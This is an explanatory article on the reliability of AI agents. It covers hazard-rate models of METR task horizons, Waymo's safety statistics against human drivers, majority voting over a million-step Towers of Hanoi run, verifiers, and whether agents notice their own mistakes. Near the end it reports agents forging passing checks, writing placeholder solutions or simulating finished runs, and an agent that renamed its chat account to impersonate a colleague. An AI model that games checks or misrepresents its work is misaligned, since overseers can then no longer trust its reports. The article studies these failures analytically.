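Here the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and β measures how steeply success falls with length. When β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

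In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation of METR's results. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, given that it hasn't failed yet. This chance is called the hazard rate, and if it is constant, an agent has a half-life like a radioactive atom:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. This is p^n with minutes in place of steps. The longest task that an agent completes with probability q is then

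t = h × log₂(1/q)

This gives 0.32h for q = 80% and 0.0145h, or 1/69 of the 50% horizon, for q = 99%. An agent that completes half of ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about three hours and 13 minutes, and 99% of tasks that take just under nine minutes.

METR's data can be used to check the first of these ratios. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so on METR's curve the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted this curve to the individual runs that METR has published. In the older of two releases, β was 1.07 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, so their 80% horizons were 27% and 29% of their 50% horizons, a little below Ord's 32%. In the newer release, β was at most 1 for 19 of 20 models, so their ratios were 25% or less.

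These aren't METR's figures, and Zhao's method differs from METR's official one, but they suggest that agents fall further short at high reliability than they would if the hazard rate were constant.

### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Researchers had by then fitted curves that allow the hazard to change during a task, such as the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

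Here s sets the time scale. When κ is 1 the hazard is constant, and when κ is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Zhao cites an analysis by Fergus Hamilton that found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life after all, because their hazard declines during a task.

The same curve can appear whether or not the risk of failure falls during individual tasks. The risk could plausibly fall because an agent that misunderstands a request may fail however long the task is, while one that has understood it and chosen a sensible approach may be past the point where failure is most likely.

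Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task. The agent completes 72% of one-hour tasks, 26.9% of nine-hour tasks and 25.0% of ten-hour tasks. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from easy ones. Someone who read these figures as a record of one typical task would therefore mistakenly infer that its hazard falls, with 28% of runs failing in the first hour but only 7% of the surviving runs failing in the tenth. The 80% horizon is also about a quarter of the 50% horizon, well below Ord's 32%, although every task follows his original model.

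Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that mixing tasks could have this effect. Zhao proves more generally that if β is less than 1 on METR's curve, a constant, falling or rising hazard within each task can produce exactly the same curve, depending on how the difficulty of the tasks varies. More data of the same kind therefore wouldn't help determine which kind of hazard is present.

Zhao argues that repeated runs of the same task can help. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 56%, the same as the agent's success rate on two-hour tasks. The two rates are always equal when the hazard is constant within each task, because two hours of work carry the same risk whether they come in one run or two. If the hazard rises during a task, the agent is less likely to complete a task twice as long than to succeed in both runs of the original, and the reverse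 is true if the hazard falls.

Agents tend to get the same result each time they attempt a task. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent.

Using repeated runs, Zhao found no convincing sign that the hazard falls for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older release, the data suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the basic analysis also suggested a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models, but it did so for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from timing people rather than from estimates.

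Alfredo Merlet Echavarría also analysed the same data, measuring how much an agent's 50% horizon shrinks if it has to succeed in four runs out of four. On average, the horizon shrank by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. A constant hazard in each task would shrink it by a factor of four, so this result too suggests a rising hazard, although it isn't independent evidence.

Zhao's conclusions rest on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. A fault on a shared server may cause runs launched at the same time to fail together, which would look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. The result held for all five of the strongest models in the older release. In the newer release, only five models had enough data for the comparison, and the result held for three of them.

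Treating a ten-hour task as a longer one-hour task is also a problem, because the ten-hour task may require harder ideas or more coordination between parts. If difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time, the hazard would appear to rise even if the agent doesn't become more likely to fail as it works. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same task at several lengths, but METR's data include each task at only one length.

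The paper is new, has a single author, and credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics and code, so other researchers should check the estimates. The central objection is easier to trust because readers can check the example with easy and hard tasks by hand.

### Why forecasts at high reliability disagree

For an agent that will work without supervision, the 99% horizon may matter more than the 50% horizon. The table below shows the horizons that three curves give for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The parameters of the Weibull and METR curves are chosen so that their 80% horizons also match.

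| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 13 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 52 seconds |
| METR's curve (β = 0.86) | 2 hours | 2.9 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Weibull curve (κ = 0.7) | 2 hours | 1.4 minutes | 3 seconds |

The curves all meet at 50%. At 99%, the longest predicted horizon is about six times the shortest, and at 99.9% it is more than 16 times the shortest. Measuring the 80% horizon would rule out the constant hazard in this example, but the other two curves would still differ by a factor of two at 99% and nearly four at 99.9%.

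Other plausible curves are even less encouraging. If an agent misunderstood 2% of requests, however short the task, its success rate could never reach 99%, so it would have no 99% horizon. A test with few short tasks might not reveal this.

The 80% horizon also depends on what the researcher estimates. Jonas Moss allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and according to Zhao, this changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. This happens because an agent's success rate on a typical two-hour task differs from its average over all two-hour tasks, which include some it almost always fails.

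If the decline in hazard is real, the agent in the table would do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than it would with a constant hazard. With the Weibull curve, it would succeed on 40-hour tasks 16% of the time instead of 6%, but its 99% horizon would be about one-sixth as long because more of its failures would happen early. Someone who can discard failed attempts might care more about the higher success rate on 40-hour tasks, while someone who needs every attempt to work would care more about the shorter 99% horizon.

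If the decline instead comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, an owner who could recognise the easy ones in advance could give the agent longer work at the same reliability. In the example with two kinds of task, the 99% horizon is about 1.6 minutes for the mixture but 8.7 minutes, more than five times as long, for the easy tasks alone. The agent's own confidence would be a convenient way to identify the easy tasks, but the Princeton results suggest that on open-ended tasks this confidence hasn't become noticeably better at separating likely successes from likely failures.

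## Rare situations and the proof of a very low error rate

Some tasks are hard for a machine because it has rarely encountered anything like them. A driverless car passes traffic lights all day but may go months without encountering a police officer who waves cars through a red light. Developers can therefore fix common errors early, while many rare situations continue to cause the remaining errors.

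### Why each nine can take ten times the experience

Suppose every taxi trip contains one situation that the driver has to know how to handle. Nine kinds of situation each come up in 10% of trips, another nine in 1%, another nine in 0.1%, and so on without end. A program handles a situation wrongly the first time it meets that kind, and correctly ever after. If a kind comes up in a share f of trips, the chance that the program hasn't met it after N trips is (1 − f)^N. Its expected error rate on the next trip is therefore

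the sum of f × (1 − f)^N over all kinds of situation

This comes to 4.2% after 100 trips, 0.42% after 1,000 and 0.042% after 10,000, so each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many trips. After N trips, the program has encountered most of the situations that occur more often than once in N trips, and its remaining errors come mainly from rarer ones.

The pattern depends on how common rare situations are in total. In this example, situations that are ten times rarer together occur on a tenth as many trips. If each rarer group instead contained five times as many kinds of situation as the one before, it would account for half as many trips. Ten times the experience would then only halve the error rate, and cutting the error rate tenfold would take about 2,100 times the experience. But if every kind of situation occurred on at least 0.1% of trips, the error rate after 10,000 trips would be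 below one in two million. Nobody has a complete list of the situations that can arise on a road, so nobody knows exactly which case applies to driving.

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software, calls the work of removing these errors the "march of nines". He told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 podcast that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about the same amount of work. He thought his team had got through two or three nines in five years. Gorman (2026) similarly claims in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* that going from 99% to 99.9% in software is as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Both base their claims on experience and don't offer measurements.

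Each nine can require ten times as much experience as the last and still take the same amount of work if experience grows exponentially. Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024 and 271 million by June 2026. If its total kept growing at that pace, it would increase tenfold about every two years, and each nine would take about as long as the last. Gorman also makes the more pessimistic claim that effort rises exponentially towards a wall at 100%. If every nine took the same amount of work, five nines would take only five times as much as one.

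The taxi example also assumes that the program learns nothing about one kind of situation from another. An American drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), so Waymo's cars have driven more than 300 times that distance. Yet a person who has never come across a flooded road can work out that driving into one is dangerous. A program that generalised this well could handle many rare situations correctly the first time.

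Simulation is another way around the problem, because engineers can stage a rare event as often as they like. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, but the engineers could reconstruct these crashes only because they had already happened.

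### How many clean trials a proof takes

Even a program that has learned to handle almost everything may need a very long test to prove it. If a system fails in a share e of independent trials, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − e)^n. This falls to 5% when

e ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. Showing that a system is 99.99% reliable therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and each further nine takes ten times as many. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 47,000.

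A system that only just meets the standard will probably fail this test. If its true error rate is one in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error, while a system with an error rate of one in 100,000 has a 74% chance. Developers who want to prove a given error rate in a reasonable time therefore need a system whose true error rate is much lower.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within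 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would require data on nearly 100 deaths.

Waymo's 271 million miles come close to the first of these totals, but its record includes a fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo car, falling into the road and being hit by another vehicle, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

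The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted crashes in four urban areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Human drivers there were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that its rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly three times the human rate.

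If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the same rate as human drivers, we would expect about six in 271 million miles. At half that rate, we would expect three, but there could easily be one or six by chance. 271 million miles is still too few to measure Waymo's rate precisely.

### Driverless cars against human drivers

Crashes that injure people without killing them are common enough to compare. The table gives the main results, all for driverless cars on roads other than freeways. The human benchmarks are crash rates for the areas where Waymo operates.

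| Type of crash | Period and distance | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | To October 2023, 7 million miles | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% | Kusano and colleagues |
| Any injury | To December 2024, 50 million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | Teoh and colleagues |
| Any injury | To June 2026, 271 million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | Waymo |
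| Serious injury or death | To June 2026, 271 million miles | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | Waymo |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | To June 2026, 271 million miles | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | Waymo |
| Serious enough to report to police | To December 2024, 50 million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | Teoh and colleagues |

The first row comes from *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash data to human*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues from Waymo's own research programme. A second peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the work to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo uses the same methods for its latest figures and publishes the data so that others can check them.

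At the latest rates, a person who drove 850,000 miles on these streets would be in about 3.2 injury crashes, and a Waymo car would be in about 0.6 over the same distance. This is a large improvement, but only about three quarters of a nine. The reduction in serious injuries is larger but less certain, because it is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. The true reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%.

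The estimated reduction in crashes depends on the human benchmark. Drivers don't report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from official records and raises the benchmark to match. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

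Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies, because companies at the time had to report even trivial contact between a driverless car and another object. They judged that 22% of the incidents were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. The judgment was subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars.

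Their results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, although the Austin figure came from only two crashes. The study is a preprint and still relies on Waymo for the number of miles driven. No other company published enough mileage data to be included, so the results cover only Waymo.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has stayed between 81% and 85% while the distance driven has grown almost fortyfold, so the figures don't show its error rate falling tenfold with each tenfold increase in mileage. This is weak evidence against the taxi example, because the first study included only about three injury crashes, and Waymo has since moved into new areas. Many of the remaining crashes may also have little to do with its software.

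Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes up to June 2026, and 88 of these were rear-end collisions. Such collisions happened only 48% less often than with human drivers, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections happened 96% less often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and that difference could be due to chance. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was the main cause of five of its 64 reportable crashes, and possibly of five more.

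Better software can prevent some of these crashes, for example by braking more gently, but it can't stop every other driver from making a mistake. Unlike an error rate, a crash rate includes crashes the car could not have avoided and leaves out mistakes that hurt nobody.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics cited by Infobae point out that Waymo's cars have expensive sensors and modern safety equipment, while the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. However, Waymo reports that in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, although the study is still under peer review and the insurer Swiss Re conducted it with Waymo.

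The objection that human benchmarks include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones is harder to answer, because no reliable data show how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The results compare Waymo with average human driving, so they don't show that it is better than the best drivers. Teoh and colleagues also say that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a system safe.

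Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries. A human-driven car always has someone inside who could get hurt, but nearly half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes had no occupants. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California still carry no passenger. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in crashes that open airbags suggests that empty cars aren't the main explanation.

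According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has a different complaint, which is that combined safety figures can work as public relations and play down unusual failures. Waymo reported 797 crashes to the federal government in one six-month period, but that number greatly overstates the danger, since about 41% of its reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. Koopman is right, though, that an average can hide particular weaknesses, and Waymo's recalls reveal several.

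### The errors that remain

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes driverless cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

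Waymo updated the affected cars in November 2025, but officials in Austin listed at least five illegal passes after an update meant to fix the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations the regulator was examining had happened after the fix.

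This history complicates the 3/n rule, which assumes that the system stays the same. A long clean record before August 2025 could not have revealed an error that the August release introduced. Waymo combines all its software versions in its crash figures because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for reliable comparisons. It therefore also tests each new version before release.

Another recall followed an incident in April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit slowed down for floodwater but didn't stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The car had detected the water, so its mistake was in deciding how to respond.

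Freeways have caused the most persistent trouble. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in November 2025, according to James (2025), in *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records what happened the following spring:

- On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Some had failed to recognise the roadworks or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.
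- Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software to recognise roadworks better, and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

The update didn't solve the problem. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway service across the country. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury.

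Seven similar errors in one day also show why a fleet's miles may not be independent trials. The cars run much the same software, so roadworks that cause an error in one car are likely to cause it in others. A thousand cars driving through ordinary junctions therefore provide less evidence about roadworks than their combined mileage suggests.

The other recall of November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic. In May, a Waymo car correctly stopped when an officer signalled, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead cleared, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the signal but didn't reliably keep following it. Before Waymo offered freeway rides, Timothy Lee had written in Understanding AI that unusual traffic and police directions were weaknesses. Both have remained difficult despite many more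 miles of driving.

Not every collision shows that the software made a mistake. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child, aged nine, had minor injuries, according to Teoh and colleagues. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports Waymo's claims that the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators are still examining the crash. Even if Waymo is right about the braking, they could conclude that a careful driver would have approached a school more slowly.

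### A large gain within a limited area

Driverless cars can be much safer than average drivers before they are near-perfect. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. If driverless cars drove all those miles at Waymo's current rate on city streets, they would be involved in injury crashes about two million times a year. The real number would probably be lower, since human drivers cause many of the crashes that Waymo's cars are in now, but further improvement would still matter.

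Waiting for perfection would have a downside too. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the choice between introducing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people and waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, introducing them earlier could prevent more harm. This result supports early use only where the cars are already safer than people, and the evidence for that doesn't cover every kind of road.

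Waymo's published comparison covers ordinary streets in five urban areas with no appreciable snowfall. It leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a separate comparison. Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff in unusual situations, so the crash rates measure the software together with this support. As of late November 2026, Waymo was still working on a remedy for how its cars handle closed freeway lanes, and the cars were not driving on freeways.

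## How errors are caught and removed

Waymo's engineers try to remove errors from the software itself. Another approach is to combine or check several attempts, any of which may fail, so that most mistakes never reach the result. Computers already rely on this. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues note in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that single bits get lost or flipped all the time, but error correction lets people treat digital communication as if this never happened.

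### Voting among repeated attempts

The simplest method is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt independently has a 90% chance of being right. The majority of three attempts is right if all three are right or exactly one is wrong:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

A majority vote is right 99.1% of the time with five attempts, 99.7% with seven and 99.9% with nine. Cutting the error rate tenfold takes only about four more attempts, whereas in the taxi example it took ten times as much experience. But voting lowers accuracy if each attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

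Voting also can't remove errors that the attempts share. Suppose every attempt fails on the same 2% of questions and has a 91.8% chance of being right on each of the rest. A single attempt is still right 90% of the time overall, but three votes now give 96.1% and five give 97.5%, and adding more votes can't raise accuracy above 98%.

Shared errors seem to be common in long tasks. In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task usually all succeed or all fail, and in those cases voting can't change the result. Rewording the request for each attempt may help, since agents are sensitive to wording. Using models from different companies may also help. Neither helps if the mistake comes from something all the attempts rely on, such as a wrong figure in a file.

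### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, used voting to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes more than a million moves. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller towards the top. The player moves the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

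The researchers sent the model a separate request for each move, containing the current position, the previous move and a short procedure. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move with another disk. The model replied with its move and the new position, which went into the next request. It therefore never had to read a long record of earlier moves, where it might lose track.

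For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table shows what this means for a model that gets 99.9% of single moves right.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
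|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A lead of three takes only slightly more than three votes per move on average, because the first three answers are nearly always the same. Meyerson and colleagues used this lead with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old, and the system made every move correctly. More advanced reasoning models made about as many errors per move and would have cost thousands of dollars more.

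Voting adds little compute here because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so total compute grows as s × ln s. At 99.9% accuracy per move, raising the required lead by one vote is enough to handle a task about a thousand times as long. Splitting the task into single moves is essential, because a model asked for 1,000 moves at once would get them all right only 37% of the time. If asked for 10,000, it would do so about once in 22,000 attempts, so voting would need an enormous number of answers.

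The researchers also discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked the model again. Long answers usually came from a model that had become confused. Past about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten. These answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but the confusion tended to recur at the same steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps in the whole run. When the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong much more often.

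Move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. These answers gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, which split their votes. The right answer won, but if a wrong answer had been the most common one at any step, it would probably have ruined the run. An earlier check had found no shared errors in two trials of the same 10,000 moves, but that sample was too small to rule out shared errors that affect only a few moves in a million.

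### What the puzzle supplied

A few lines of ordinary code can solve the Towers of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out a known procedure for a very long time. The result therefore refutes the idea that a language model's errors must ruin any long task, but the puzzle has features that most long tasks lack:

- **Known steps.** The researchers could divide the task into moves in advance, and each request fitted in a short prompt.
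- **A known procedure.** The model didn't have to work out a strategy.
- **One right answer per step.** A program could count votes by looking for exact matches.
- **Free mistakes.** A wrong vote cost a fraction of a cent and didn't move a disk.

Voting also can't correct a wrong procedure. The procedure in the prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, a system that followed it perfectly would vote unanimously on each of more than two million moves and end with the stack on the second peg instead of the third.

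An AI shopkeeper like Luna has none of these advantages. Ten sensible suggestions for its next step might all be different, and even if most of them agreed, they might rest on the same false assumption about what customers want. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a version in which the models also decide how to divide the problem, and vote on that too. With enough votes, it solved every problem multiplying two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a single right answer, and it is unclear how many important tasks can be divided into steps this simple.

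### Choosing between attempts

Two programmers may fix the same fault with different code, so a vote may have no matching answers to count. A verifier, any procedure that checks whether an output is correct, can judge each attempt separately. With a perfect verifier, a system would succeed whenever at least one of its k attempts was correct, so its success rate would equal pass@k, but real verifiers reject some correct outputs and accept some incorrect ones.

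In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to judge recorded runs by AI agents. In one set of 600 software tasks, the agent had failed about half. The published results imply that GPT-5.5 accepted 45% of the successful runs and 18% of the failed ones.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and this judge reviews 1,000 of them. It will accept about 405 of the 900 good runs and 18 of the 100 bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted run is good is

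405 / (405 + 18) = 95.7%

The judge cuts the error rate from 10% to 4.3%, but it also rejects more than half of the good work. Rerunning the agent until the judge accepts a run doesn't lower the error rate further, because each new run is just as likely to be wrongly accepted.

The same calculation is easier with odds:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of good work accepted / share of bad work accepted)

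Here the odds that a piece of work is good rise from 9 to 1 to 22.5 to 1 when the judge accepts it, because the judge is 2.5 times as likely to accept good work as bad. Raising the share of good work from 90% to 99.9% would require a ratio of 111 instead of 2.5, so a judge that accepted 90% of the good work could accept only about 0.8% of the bad. Verification is least reliable on tasks the agent usually fails. If only 1% of runs were good, about 97.5% of the runs accepted by the original judge would still be bad.

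Better verifiers are possible without larger models. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters, to find mistakes that people had marked in recorded runs. In software and computer-use tasks, none of the six general-purpose models tested could identify the exact step of the first mistake in more than a third of the failed runs, although GPT-5.5 came within three steps about half the time.

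The researchers then used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%. Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% when it chose from the same attempts. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Scout's gain is seven or eight tasks. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, only 1.2 percentage points better than a single attempt by the best agent listed.

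This method makes several complete attempts and discards all but one. That works for a program in a test environment, but an agent that emails customers can't send five versions and then keep the best.

### Proof checkers, tests and model judges

Mathematics has verifiers that almost never accept incorrect proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many included proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. OpenAI said the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

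A Lean proof can be thousands of lines long and come from a model that often makes mistakes, but the checker will reject it if a single step is invalid. The checker would normally accept an invalid proof only if the checking program itself had a fault. A model that can make unlimited attempts can therefore be wrong almost every time and still produce a proof that mathematicians can rely on.

The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one. Suppose someone asks for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers, but forgets to write "positive". The checker will correctly accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A person still has to compare the two statements. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it can be hard when the formal statement depends on long chains of definitions.

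Software tests are weaker because they try only some of the possible inputs. A program that sorts 100 test lists correctly may fail on an empty one. A language model used as a judge can assess almost anything, including an essay or a business plan, but it accepts much more bad work and may miss the same errors as the model it is judging.

An agent may also be able to tamper with the check. Rahman and colleagues found runs in which agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. Agents did this most often in open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic test would expose it. A verifier's measured error rate may therefore be too low once an agent has learned what it accepts.

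### Whether agents notice their own mistakes

Checking a run after it finishes is too late to save the work, so it would be better if agents corrected themselves during the run. Rahman and colleagues studied this in 2,518 runs of software, computer-use and biological data analysis tasks. In each run, annotators marked the first decision that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution.

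Agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained such a mistake, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged it. They usually noticed only after something visibly broke, such as a command returning an error message. Without such a sign, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

In software tasks, AI agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time. In computer-use tasks, agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the recovery in software tasks to the feedback that software provides, because a failing test reveals a problem the agent missed. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that feedback caused the difference.

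Errors in these runs were far from independent, although the simple formula for long tasks assumes that they are. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Streaks of wrong steps therefore averaged only about 1.7 steps in software and 2.4 in computer use. Agents soon returned to steps that were sensible in themselves, but these steps often built on the earlier mistake. In 84% of failed runs in these two areas, the last step looked correct on its own, so checking only that step would have found no error.

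The study describes its recovery and detection results as directional, because they come from smaller samples than its other results. AI judges decided whether an agent had noticed its mistake. The results also leave out about 43% of failed runs, which had no single decisive mistake and went wrong gradually.

A smaller study suggests that agents often have the information they need and don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, something the agents saw or wrote contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

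These percentages don't measure how often such systems correct themselves, because the sample contains only failures. A run in which an agent spotted and fixed a fault would probably have succeeded, and so been left out. A Claude model did all the annotation. In the 88 runs that also had human labels, it often placed the origin of the failure earlier than people placed the decisive step, although the two labels measure slightly different things.

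### Damage that nobody can undo

One remedy is to save the agent's state regularly and restore an earlier state when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after being restored.

Going back to an earlier step also doesn't undo the agent's effects on the outside world. In one recorded run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's earlier memory would have left the account renamed.

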